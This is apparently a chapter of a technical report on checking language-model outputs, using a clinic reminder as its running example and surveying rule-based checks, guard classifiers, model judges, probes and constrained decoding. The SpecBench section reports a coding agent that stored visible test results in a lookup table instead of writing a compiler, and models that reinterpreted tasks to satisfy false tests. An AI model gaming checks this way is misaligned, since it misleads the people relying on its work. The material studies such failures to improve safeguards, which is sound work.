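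Revision can change the meaning of a text even when the model isn't optimizing a score. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with feedback from a human expert. The models' revisions differed more from the originals than the students' own revisions did, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the advantages "do not outweigh the persistent cons". In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the comparison. The researchers measured the overall shift with embeddings, which are poor at detecting contradictions, so the reversed sentence is clearer evidence of changed meaning than the averages.

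#### Follow-up work on programs

Newer and larger experiments use programs, where hidden tests can measure the errors that visible tests miss. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required.

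Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed the hidden ones. The pass rate for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so current models may do better. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

The most extreme program was supposed to be a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a computer. Instead, the agent had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the selection software chose the table because it scored higher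 on the visible tests.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote a separate fix for each tested feature, and the fixes did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Adding tests of combined features narrowed the average gap between visible and hidden pass rates from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

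Models also follow wrong feedback. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, swapped the expected results of two tests in each of 184 programming tasks. All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate as they revised, because they changed correct programs to satisfy the false tests. They seldom hard-coded the wrong result. For most models, the most common error was reinterpreting the task so that the false test seemed right, which is harder to notice than hard-coding. Training on examples with wrong feedback helped. One small model's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over the revisions without this training and rose from 47.7% to 50.5% with it.

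Even carefully written checks can give wrong feedback. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports 28 defects in the checking programs for its own benchmark. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted faulty work. The true imbalance may be smaller, since people investigate unexpected failures more readily than passes. In one of the false accepts, a program that was supposed to simulate fluid flow reported its own error measure as zero, and the check accepted that number. A check should calculate such a value itself.

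*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a case study of models that edit code for drawing figures, recommends evaluating a check's verdicts separately from its feedback. A check can be good at spotting faults but poor at explaining them. The study also recommends testing checks inside the revision loop, because wrongly accepting an output ends the revision before its errors are fixed.

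The clinic could follow SpecBench's design by keeping one test out of the feedback. For example, staff could list the facts that each of 200 reminders must contain and check the revised texts against the lists, without showing the lists to the model. If revised reminders pass the ordinary checks but omit more of these facts than fresh drafts, the clinic should regenerate reminders or send the template instead of revising.

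## Subtle errors in text that passed its checks

A subtle error is a mistake in meaning in a text that satisfies every rule. The table lists six kinds, each with a version of Maria's reminder that passes all three of the clinic's checks. Each version differs from the earlier reminder only in the change shown.

| Kind of error | Change to the reminder | Rule that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | "You have an appointment on Tuesday 12 May at 11:30 in Room 4." | Compare the time with the appointment book |
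| Reversed negation | "Please eat after midnight." | Require the words "do not eat" |
| Omitted warning | The fasting instruction is missing | Require the words "do not eat" |
| Unsupported claim | Adds "Parking at the clinic is free." | No simple rule; a classifier can compare each sentence with the record |
| Unsuitable tone | Adds "One missed breakfast won't hurt you!" | None; a word list catches insults but not this sentence |
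| Answer to the wrong question | "We can offer you an appointment on Tuesday 12 May at 10:30 in Room 4. To accept, call 555-0142." | Require the words "You have an appointment" |

All the facts in the last version are correct, but the model wrote an offer instead of a reminder. Maria could conclude that she will lose the appointment unless she calls.

The rules in the table catch these particular texts but can miss other errors of the same kind. "Please do not eat before midnight" reverses the instruction but still contains the required words. Unsupported claims and unsuitable tone are harder to catch, because a developer can't list in advance everything a model might wrongly add.

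### Errors in clinical notes

Some doctors use software that drafts visit notes from the audio of consultations. The doctor has to read each draft before signing it, so these notes are a good source of real examples of subtle errors.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes drafts from a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic. The software turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. A restricted-term filter would pass both sentences because the drug names are gone. Another draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about their cancer history. A filter that restricted the word "chemotherapy" would catch this error but also reject accurate accounts of that history.

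Omissions seem to be the most common fault. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found deleted words or omissions in all of them. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found infrequent omissions and invented statements in its own pilot, and cites earlier work in which omissions were the most frequent error. A doctor who remembers the consultation may notice a gap, but Maria has no such memory to check her reminder against if it leaves out the fasting instruction.

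### The Woebot trial

In the autumn of 2023, Woebot Health, the developer of a self-help chatbot for mood and anxiety, ran a two-week trial of model-written replies that had passed checks. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 160 adults to two versions of the chatbot. OpenAI models wrote some of the replies in the version that 81 people used, and the other 79 used a version based on fixed rules.

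The version with generated text had several layers of guardrails:

- A classifier looked for signs that users intended to harm themselves or others. It kept such messages away from the model, and the app offered the user a list of helplines.
- A second classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise.
- The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
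- Microsoft's content filter screened both the prompts and the outputs.
- Rule-based checks tested whether each output had the required XML tags and whether it contained a word from a banned list.

Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and saw no violations. Afterward, two members of the study team read each of the 2,207 generated replies, and the lead investigator settled any disagreements. The reviewers checked for advice, diagnoses, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions, and found none.

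The reviewers also recorded four undesired replies that broke none of these rules. Three were in Spanish, all sent to one user in a single session after the user had written in Spanish. The fourth was to a user who had said only that they felt "hungover". It said that this often happens after drinking too much, and "that can mean having a good time and creating memories".

This reply passed the software's checks for format and banned words, but it makes an unsupported claim about a good time the user had not mentioned. Its tone is also unsuitable, since it presents heavy drinking favorably to someone using an app for mood and anxiety. A longer list of banned words would hardly have helped, because "drinking" and "good time" are harmless in most replies and some users need to talk about alcohol.

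Another result suggests that misunderstandings were more common than the four undesired replies indicate. The chatbot summarized each user's problem and asked, "Is that right?" Users confirmed 286 of 292 summaries from the generative version, compared with 178 of 258 from the rule-based one. The six unconfirmed summaries from the generative version, about 2%, did not count as violations because no guardrail covered misunderstanding. The question let users check the summary's meaning, which a one-way text message does not allow.

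#### What zero failures can establish

If n independent replies contain no failure, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is the value of p at which a result this good would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 2,207, the limit is 0.14%. But replies to the same user are not independent, as the three Spanish replies illustrate, so it is more cautious to count users. With 81 users and no failures, the limit is 3.6% of users receiving at least one violation in two weeks. In a service with 10,000 similar users, up to 360 could therefore receive one in that time.

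The company's staff ran the study and coded the replies, and no outside reviewer repeated the coding. The staff looked for violations of the prompt's four rules, so the 100% success rate covers only those rules.

The design also can't separate the effect of the output checks from that of the other guardrails, because no group used the model without the output checks. The prompt and the input filters may have prevented every violation before the output checks ran. The paper does not report how often the format check or the banned-word check rejected a reply. Campellone and colleagues suggest a follow-up study to measure the effect of each layer.

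### Medical answers that passed five sets of rules

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) compared the results of rule-based checks with a doctor's opinion. Models answered clinical questions and filled in a "safety card" with each answer. The card records the kind of answer (from general education to a diagnosis), how confident the model is and what information is missing.

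The system then checks the answer and its card against fifteen fixed rules in five groups. For example, an answer labeled as general education fails if it gives a specific drug dose. For most failures, the model can try up to twice to repair the answer. If the answer still fails, the user gets a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider".

The rules worked almost perfectly by the study's own measure. Llama 3.1 70B broke a rule in 24.9% of its unchecked answers on 2,935 scenarios based on records from three hospitals. After checks and repairs, no delivered answer broke a rule, and 98.0% of answers reached the user.

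An emergency physician then read 50 of the final texts without knowing the verdicts. Of 30 answers that had passed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them at the most severe level. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug recommendation. The other 20 texts were preset messages that had replaced rejected answers. None was harmful, but all lacked critical information.

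The same system thus had a violation rate of 0% and a potential harm rate of about 17%. The harm rate is imprecise because it comes from one reviewer and 30 answers, and its 95% interval is 7% to 34%. The model also dates from 2024, and a better one would probably make fewer such errors.

A dangerous answer can pass because one of the rules depends on the model's own judgment. If the card recommends urgent care, the answer must contain one of 14 phrases that tell the patient to seek it. But a model that overlooks an emergency does not recommend urgent care on the card, so the rule never applies.

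### Drug names in safety reports

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for side effects after they reach the market. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, trained a small model to turn Japanese side-effect reports from the drug company GSK into English narratives.

The researchers treated an invented drug name as an error that must never get through. Their rule looks up drug names in the source and the translation, using dictionaries that link brand names to generic ones. If a drug appears in only one text, the software holds the report for correction. In a random sample of 20 cases, the rule caught every invented drug name that human reviewers had found.

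The rule missed a misspelled drug name when the translation also spelled that name correctly elsewhere, because the correct spelling satisfied the comparison and the misspelled one matched nothing in the dictionary.

The drug-name rule did not check for most of the other errors. Experts reviewed 210 translations that no guardrail had filtered. At least 60% contained a wrong date or time, at least 60% had a wrong or missing side effect or outcome, and about 16% gave a wrong dosage. These rates come from a much weaker model than today's, but a drug-name rule would miss a wrong date from any model.

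Hakim and colleagues also tested whether the model's uncertainty could reveal faulty reports. For each token, they measured how widely the model spread its probabilities. Clinically accurate reports tended to have higher uncertainty than inaccurate ones, so a check that sent only the most uncertain reports to a reviewer would have tended to miss the faulty ones.

Newer systems still need supervision. The review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* concludes that language models are better suited to supporting experts than to working alone.

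### Rules for numbers

The simplest source-matching rule extracts every number from the output and rejects the text if any of them is missing from the source. It catches an incorrect time of 11:30 in Maria's reminder unless 11:30 appears somewhere in her record. If she also has a follow-up appointment on 19 May at 11:30, the faulty reminder passes.

Such mix-ups can be more common than invented numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) compared 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents with the files the agents had produced. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A rule that only checked whether the number appeared in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values. A clinic's short record offers far fewer chances for a mix-up than an agent's files, which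 can hold thousands of results.

The researchers built a stricter check that also compares the words around each number with the labels in the files. It certifies a number only if the match is better than for other numbers nearby. People judged that 78 of the 85 certified claims (92%) could be traced to the right source.

However, the check certified only 23% of all claims, and in two samples of the rest, 57% and 72% were traceable too. A loop that rejected every uncertified number would mostly reject correct ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore recommend sending uncertified claims to a person instead of treating them as false. The clinic's comparison with its appointment book avoids this problem because the book labels the time of each appointment.

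#### Exact matches and allowances

Requiring numbers to match exactly causes some correct text to be rejected. In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested a system in which one program chooses credit cards for a customer and a language model explains the choice. The model also lists the numbers, names and evidence behind each claim, and the software compares this list with the program's results. The check counted 388 number errors in 150 explanations from GPT-4o mini and none from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the 388 were only differences in format, such as 2400.0 instead of 2400.00. In a small human study, all three raters accepted the values in four items that the check had rejected, mostly because of format differences.

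The check also causes false accepts, because it tests only the numbers in the model's list. If the model mentions a number in the explanation but leaves it off the list, the check doesn't test it. A developer can avoid this by extracting the numbers from the text the user will see.

Gupta's results also show why a pass rate can mislead. After one round of repairs, the share of Sonnet's claims that passed every rule rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the average number of accepted claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. The explanations had become slightly more reliable by the check's standard but less informative.

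*EpiNarrate* (2026), a system that summarizes epidemic forecasts, uses a language model to check numbers. The check accepts rounding (5% for 4.8%), rewording ("16.6% reduction" for −16.6%), and the difference between two numbers in the source. Each allowance prevents false rejections but lets more wrong numbers through. If a source contained ten numbers, a check that accepted the sum and difference of any pair would allow up to 90 additional values, two for each of the 45 pairs. For appointment times, the clinic should accept other formats, such as "10.30 am", but no rounding or arithmetic.

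### Rules for quotations

A sentence can be false even when the number in it is correct. One remedy is to make the model support each statement with a quotation from the source. Handschuh and colleagues use code to check whether the quotation occurs verbatim in the source and whether the stated value occurs in the quotation. A reader or another program can then trace each statement to its source.

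The rule can confirm that the quoted words exist, but not that they support the statement. Suppose a receptionist wrote in Maria's record: "Patient asked to move to 11:30, no slot free." A model could give 11:30 as the appointment time and quote "move to 11:30". The quotation is verbatim and contains the value, so it passes both tests. *Confident but unsupported*, a study of how models assess drug-related liver injury, describes a similar problem in which an answer cites valid records but overstates indirect evidence.

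Exact quotation also requires a capable model. Handschuh and colleagues found that a strict quotation rule lowered a small open model's score for extracting facts from 60% to 45%. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, often had the right value but could not copy the supporting words exactly, so the rule rejected correct answers.

### Rules for required statements

To catch omissions, a rule can require certain statements whenever the source calls for them, as the clinic's check for "do not eat" does.

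Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, applied rules of this kind to computer code. Their system turns sentences such as "Patients may view their own records" into code that controls access to data. If a model drops the condition "their own", the code still runs and passes the ordinary checks for valid code, but every patient can read every record.

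The researchers' rule searches the original sentence for words such as "their own". If it finds them, the code has to compare the owner of the record with the person asking. A similar rule covers words for a record's status, such as "pending". If the code lacks the required condition, the model gets a message naming it and tries again.

| Condition in the original sentence | Present with a single prompt | Present with the full system |
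|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The samples are tiny, and the full system also broke each sentence into parts before writing code, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement. The rules also protect only the two kinds of condition that the researchers anticipated. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to add others, such as "during business hours".

A required phrase can also appear in a sentence with the opposite meaning. Handschuh and colleagues describe a rule that requires the word "admitted" in replies to university applicants. Since "not admitted" contains "admitted", a reply that wrongly rejects someone passes. They recommend that the model also give the decision in a separate field, which code can compare exactly. This catches a wrong decision in the field, though the sentence could still contradict the field.

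Coverage checks have a similar weakness if they examine something other than the finished text. *EpiNarrate* requires the model to write notes before each point of a summary, and these notes include the rows of the source table it used. Software counts the rows in the notes and reports any that are missing, then deletes the notes. A row that appears in the notes but not in the finished summary therefore counts as covered.

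#### Reading the facts back

A more thorough method uses a second model to list the facts in the finished text, then uses rules to compare that list with the facts the text was supposed to state. For "Please do not eat before midnight", the second model should list midnight as the end of fasting, which conflicts with the record.

Handschuh and colleagues report on a programming contest entry that used this method on 2,078 instructions. Using a 70-billion-parameter model as the second reader cut the share of instructions with a changed meaning from 4.6% to 0.2%, or from about 96 to about four. The second reader has to be a different model, or at least use a different prompt, because otherwise it may repeat the first model's misreading.

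### Letting code write the facts

The clinic can also prevent factual errors by not letting the model write the facts. In one design by Handschuh and colleagues, the model isn't given the value. It writes the words before and after a gap, and code inserts the value from the record. The software rejects the model's words if they contain a digit, to keep an invented number from appearing next to the correct one.

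A contest entry that generated emergency alerts used a weaker version of this design, in which the model still saw the facts. Code built each message around the official name of the hazard, and a small model filled slots in it. The official name and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated the alert freely. A larger model reached 98% with slots and 71% without. The test counted any change of wording as a failure, so many of the free translations that failed may still have been accurate.

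This method keeps the value correct, but the model can still make errors in the sentence around it. The model could write "Your appointment is no longer at", and code would add "10:30". The model could also add "so please arrive by half past eleven", which gives the wrong time without using a digit. To exclude such errors, the clinic would have to write the whole sentence in advance and let the model write only the greeting. The result would be close to the template that the clinic already uses as its fallback.

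### Finding the errors that remain

None of these rules would reject "One missed breakfast won't hurt you!" or the reply about the hangover. To learn how often such texts get through, someone has to read a sample of the messages that passed.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a practical way to do such an audit. During a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used software that drafted 7,545 visit notes, and they checked 356 of the notes for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, invented statements and bias. They rated each error from 0 to 5 for how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it. With these ratings, an audit can give a missing allergy more weight than a clumsy phrase.

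The clinic could use the six kinds of error in the first table and the same severity scale. Each reviewer should have the appointment record next to the reminder. The formula from the Woebot trial gives the sample size. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one reminder in 1,000 has a serious error, staff would have to read about 3,000 reminders to different patients and find no serious errors. At 20 seconds each, this would take one person about 17 hours.

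## Rule-based checks compared with other output filters

Guard classifiers, model judges and probes of a model's internal activations respond to meaning, so developers can add them as filters to stop text such as "One missed breakfast won't hurt you!" Constrained decoding instead restricts what the model can write during generation.

### How the other filters reach a verdict

A guard classifier is a model trained specifically to label text. Meta's Llama Guard is a typical example. According to Dong and colleagues, it takes a user's message, the reply and a list of categories, then predicts which categories apply. Developers can write their own categories, so the clinic could add "advice about medication". The classifier may still miss some cases, because the result depends on how well the underlying model interprets that description.

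A model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to assess a text. It can assess anything the developer can describe, such as whether a reminder has a suitable tone, and can compare the reminder with the clinic's record. Many judges generate an explanation before the verdict, which makes them slow.

Decision models such as Jev and Laya have features of both. The developer supplies a question, such as "Is this text harmful?", and the model returns a probability for each allowed answer without generating text. If the question is about harm, a decision model does the same job as a guard classifier.

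An activation probe is much smaller. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and normally discards them. A linear probe turns these numbers into a probability:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. In an example with only two activations, where h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum in the exponent is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability is 0.82. Developers train the probe by running the model on labeled texts and adjusting the weights until the probabilities match the labels. The weights work only for the model that produced the activations, so a new model needs a new probe. A clinic that uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface cannot see the model's activations, so it cannot add a probe.

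Constrained decoding can enforce a format as well as exclude words. Dong and colleagues describe Guidance, a tool that lets developers specify the permitted output as a pattern or grammar and blocks tokens that cannot lead to matching text. With a pattern for 24-hour times, the model can write "10:30" but not "10:75". The pattern also allows "11:30", so it cannot ensure that the model writes the correct time.

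### Guard classifiers on prompts and on replies

Many published tests of guard classifiers cover only users' prompts, but a validation loop needs to assess the model's replies. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, measured both, using nine public collections of labeled texts. They report F1 scores, which combine the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × harmful texts caught / (2 × harmful texts caught + false accepts + false rejects)

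A score of 100% means no errors. The table shows six of the results, with the time per text.

| Guard classifier | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8% | 65.1% | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 76.5% | 81.3% | 64 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 83.7% | 79.1% | 64 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.0% | 81.0% | 792 ms |
| CoLaGuard 8B | 79.4% | 81.7% | 59 ms |
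| REALGUARD 8B | 82.8% | 81.6% | 57 ms |

Results for Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, show why the two columns need separate attention. The classifier can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. Its strict setting treats controversial texts as unsafe, and its loose setting treats them as safe. Switching from strict to loose raised the score on prompts by seven points but lowered the score on replies by two. A developer who chose the setting based on the prompt score would therefore make the output filter worse.

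GuardReasoner writes an average of 269 tokens of reasoning before its labels. REALGUARD starts from the same model, but further training replaces the written reasoning with internal steps, in which the model feeds its last activations back to itself as input. It averages fewer than two such steps per text. This made the classifier 14 times as fast and raised its score on replies by 0.6 points, a difference that matters little in practice.

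The filter gains this speed by giving up readable reasons. If an auditor wants an explanation, a separate small model writes one from the text and the stored internal steps, which takes another 245 ms. A model judge found up to 88% of these explanations acceptable. Since the small model writes them after the verdict, even an acceptable explanation may not describe what caused the verdict.

An F1 score also does not tell a developer how many acceptable texts a filter will reject. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. These three filters all have an F1 score of about 82%:

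| Harmful replies caught | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 82 | 18 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 43 |

The clinic could accept the third filter because its template is a good fallback. A chat service might prefer the first. Neither filter would detect that a reminder gives an appointment time of 11:30 instead of 10:30, because guard classifiers look for content such as hate or instructions for violence. All six faulty versions of Maria's reminder would probably pass.

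### What reviewing the output adds

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested how much an output filter adds to a prompt filter. They used 720 prompts labeled harmful and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote the replies.

In the simplest filtered setup, Jev blocked every prompt with a probability of harm of 0.5 or more. In the tiered setup, it blocked only prompts at 0.9 or more and let those below 0.3 through. For prompts in between, the model wrote a reply, and Jev assessed it without seeing the prompt. The researchers also worked out what would have happened in the tiered setup without this review.

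| Setup | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 3 of 250 (1.2%) |
| Prompt filter at 0.5 | 17 of 720 (2.4%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |
| Tiers without output review | 47 of 720 (6.5%) | 4 of 250 (1.6%) |
| Tiers with output review | 40 of 720 (5.6%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |

The tiered setup refused fewer harmless prompts than the simple filter because of its threshold, not its output review. Without the review, the setup is just a prompt filter with a threshold of 0.9, and that change alone cut these refusals from 27 to 4. Adding the review stopped seven more answers to harmful prompts but caused six more refusals of harmless ones.

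Jev reviewed 79 replies, blocking 7 of the 36 replies to harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of the 43 replies to harmless prompts (14%). Because these rates are so similar, the review can hardly raise the precision ceiling. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the review, because the 79 replies came from the prompts that Jev had found hardest to classify, and some of the replies to harmful prompts were probably harmless. When one of the researchers read 40 unfiltered answers to harmful prompts, 6 were safe.

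Jev scored the question "What is suicide?" at 0.59, so the simple filter blocked it, but the tiered setup delivered the reply because it scored only 0.03. The judo question scored 0.88 and its reply 0.80, so both setups refused a legitimate request. Choosing better thresholds improved the results on the same prompts. The tiers outperformed a well-chosen single threshold there, but not consistently on prompts set aside for testing.

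A reply is harder to judge without its prompt. "Yes, that is fine" is harmless as an answer to "Can I bring my daughter?" but dangerous as an answer to "Can I take a double dose?" Similarly, a judge needs the appointment record to assess the clinic's reminders, even though they don't answer questions.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from a commercial service. It uses classifiers mainly to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares two generations of this classifier system.

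Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers system used separate classifiers for prompts and outputs. It raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%. In the second system, a linear probe screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a larger classifier, which reads the request and reply together. The system then uses both scores to decide whether to refuse. During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation, which Cunningham et al. (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a fortieth of what running the larger classifier on every exchange would add.

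These rates are not comparable with the far worse 10.8% in the Jev study. Every harmless prompt in that study came from a collection designed to provoke false refusals, whereas ordinary users rarely ask about anything close to a weapon.

A company can also choose to accept many false rejects. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, counting correct triggers. The biology safeguards blocked nearly everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company preferred this to delaying the model by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to a less capable model, so users still got an answer.

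In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter, which reduced requests sent to the other model by about 85%. Staff spent several weeks revising the written rules that define what the classifier should block, consulting experts, creating new training examples from the rules, and retraining and retesting the classifier. By comparison, the clinic could remove "cold" from its restricted list in a minute and would know exactly which messages the change affected.

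Even after the update, the filter still blocked some requests that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic describes a wider margin for cybersecurity in the documentation for a later version, Fable 5.1, because the model had become more capable in that field. Fable 5.1's safeguards caused fewer false rejects than Fable 5's did at launch, but they were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's.

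### Do trained filters escape the faults of word lists?

A word list rejects "Stop the flu" on a poster because the list ignores context. Trained filters can take the whole sentence into account, which is the usual argument for them, but two recent studies found some that reacted to sensitive words much as a list does.

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, tested filters on Chinese questions about law and compliance. The test set included 238 legitimate questions. Many such questions contain alarming words, such as one asking whether posting radical slogans on a foreign platform is a crime under a certain article of law. The results concern prompts, not model outputs.

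| Filter | Legitimate questions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| CLM-8B, a decision model, untuned | 215 (90.34%) |
| Laya-322M, a decision model, untuned | 85 (35.71%) |
| Classifier based on word statistics | 14 (5.88%) |
| Laya-322M after training on similar questions | 1 (0.42%) |

The untuned models did worse than a simple classifier that counts words. Chen suggests treating the score as a sum in which sensitive words count toward "violation" and phrases such as "does this constitute a crime" count against it. In the untuned models, the sensitive words seem to outweigh the rest. Chen offers this as an illustration of the errors, not an account of what happens inside the model.

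Training fixed the problem almost completely, so the problem is not inherent to trained filters. But the training also lowered Laya's accuracy on a general safety test of 2,100 questions from 60.3% to 56.8%. When Chen mixed general material back into the training, accuracy on that test rose to at least 64%, and the filter kept its gains on legal questions.

The second study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026), found signs of the same fault in established guard classifiers. It compared three of them with four filters that developers use to clean training data. Two of the filters are plain word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms. The researchers ran all seven on sentences from the web that mention a person's gender or origin. The guards received each sentence as if a user had written it, so this study did not test model outputs either.

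To measure how far two filters agree, the study used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two filters each flag 10% of texts at random, they agree on 82% by chance, mostly because both accept the same text. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, and each filter flags 55% of the texts that the other flags.

Agreement (κ) with the list of sexual terms, which ignores context, was 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 for Llama Guard 3. Agreement with the other three filters was weak. A guard can therefore reproduce many of the list's verdicts, including wrong ones. This does not prove that the guards respond to single words, because text with sexual words is often sexual.

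The list of sexual terms and all three guards shared a clear bias against mentions of transgender people. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, each filter flagged these mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of other people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of mentions of transgender people and 43.6% of mentions of other people. One flagged sentence, which the human annotators would have kept, came from a review praising a drag queen character.

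The guards did no better than the filters by the annotators' judgments. The annotators, two linguistics students, would have kept 91.3% of the text that the guards flagged and 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. These percentages differ from ordinary false-reject rates because the 500 sentences included extra cases on which the systems disagreed, and because the students weighed the harm of removing a text against the harm of keeping it rather than judging whether it was safe. The students also agreed with each other on only 85% of the decisions.

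The guards did find things that the older filters could not. They flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that had passed all four filters. More than two-thirds of Llama Guard's flags on these sentences concerned privacy or intellectual property, which no filter in the study was designed to detect. The guards also differed considerably from one another. Agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard was κ = 0.60, but their agreement with Llama Guard was only 0.34 and 0.30, respectively. Replacing one guard with another therefore changes which texts pass, even if the two have similar scores on public tests.

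One remedy is to train a filter on harmless texts that resemble harmful ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes probes developed at Google DeepMind, includes such texts in both training and testing. The clinic could collect such examples from the log of wrongly rejected reminders.

### The filters side by side

Filters differ even more in speed than in accuracy. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Reflex-Guard* that model judges and cloud filters add about 250 to 900 ms to each request. Their own prompt filter runs on the developer's computers. It matches patterns in less than 0.1 ms, then converts the prompt into an embedding and classifies it. The full check takes 37.6 ms and catches 95.9% of harmful prompts. Local filters also avoid sending text to another company. This matters more to the clinic than the delay because its reminders contain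 patients' names and can wait a second.

The table combines these results with measurements from earlier sections. The labels "prompts", "outputs" and "exchanges" show what each filter examined.

| | Rule-based check | Guard classifier | Model judge | Activation probe | Constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Length, listed words, values that differ from a record | The kinds of harm in its training or category list, in any wording | Anything its prompt describes, including tone and conflicts with a source | The kinds of harm in its training, in text from one model | Nothing, but it prevents text that breaks a pattern |
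| False accepts | Outputs: 87% to 95% of numbers taken from the wrong place in a source (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Prompts: 4.1% of harmful prompts (Ahmed and colleagues). Outputs: up to 29 of 36 doubtful replies (Cognetti and Krishnamachari) | Outputs: 50.7% of wrong answers to competition mathematics problems (Iyengar) | Exchanges: one serious gap in 198,000 attempts by testers, with a classifier as second stage (Anthropic) | Outputs: 1.5% of Gemma's word-game descriptions (Candussio and colleagues) |
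| False rejects | Outputs: 5.2% to 5.6% of responses without a loop (De Negri and colleagues) | Prompts: 0.42% to 35.71% of legal questions, depending on training (Chen). Outputs: 6 of 43 doubtful replies (Cognetti and Krishnamachari) | Outputs: 6.9% of correct answers to the same problems (Iyengar) | Exchanges: 0.05% of harmless queries, with a classifier as second stage (Anthropic) | It rejects no text but can block harmless words |
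| Delay | Prompts: under 0.1 ms for patterns (Ahmed and colleagues) | Prompts and outputs: 29 to 64 ms without written reasons (Liu and colleagues) | Prompts: about 250 to 900 ms (Ahmed and colleagues) | Very small, since the activations already exist | A little at each token, but no later check |
| Cost | Almost none | A second model; 23.7% more computing in one early system (Anthropic) | Another language model call for each text | About 1% more computing, including the second stage (Anthropic) | Small, but requires control over token selection |
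| Repeatability | Same verdict every time | Nearly always the same until the model changes | Can vary from call to call | Nearly always the same until the model changes | Same restrictions, different texts |
| Ease of audit | The log can name the rule and the matching words | A label and a score, sometimes with a later explanation | Written reasons, which may not be the real cause | A score without reasons | A readable pattern, but no record of what it prevented |

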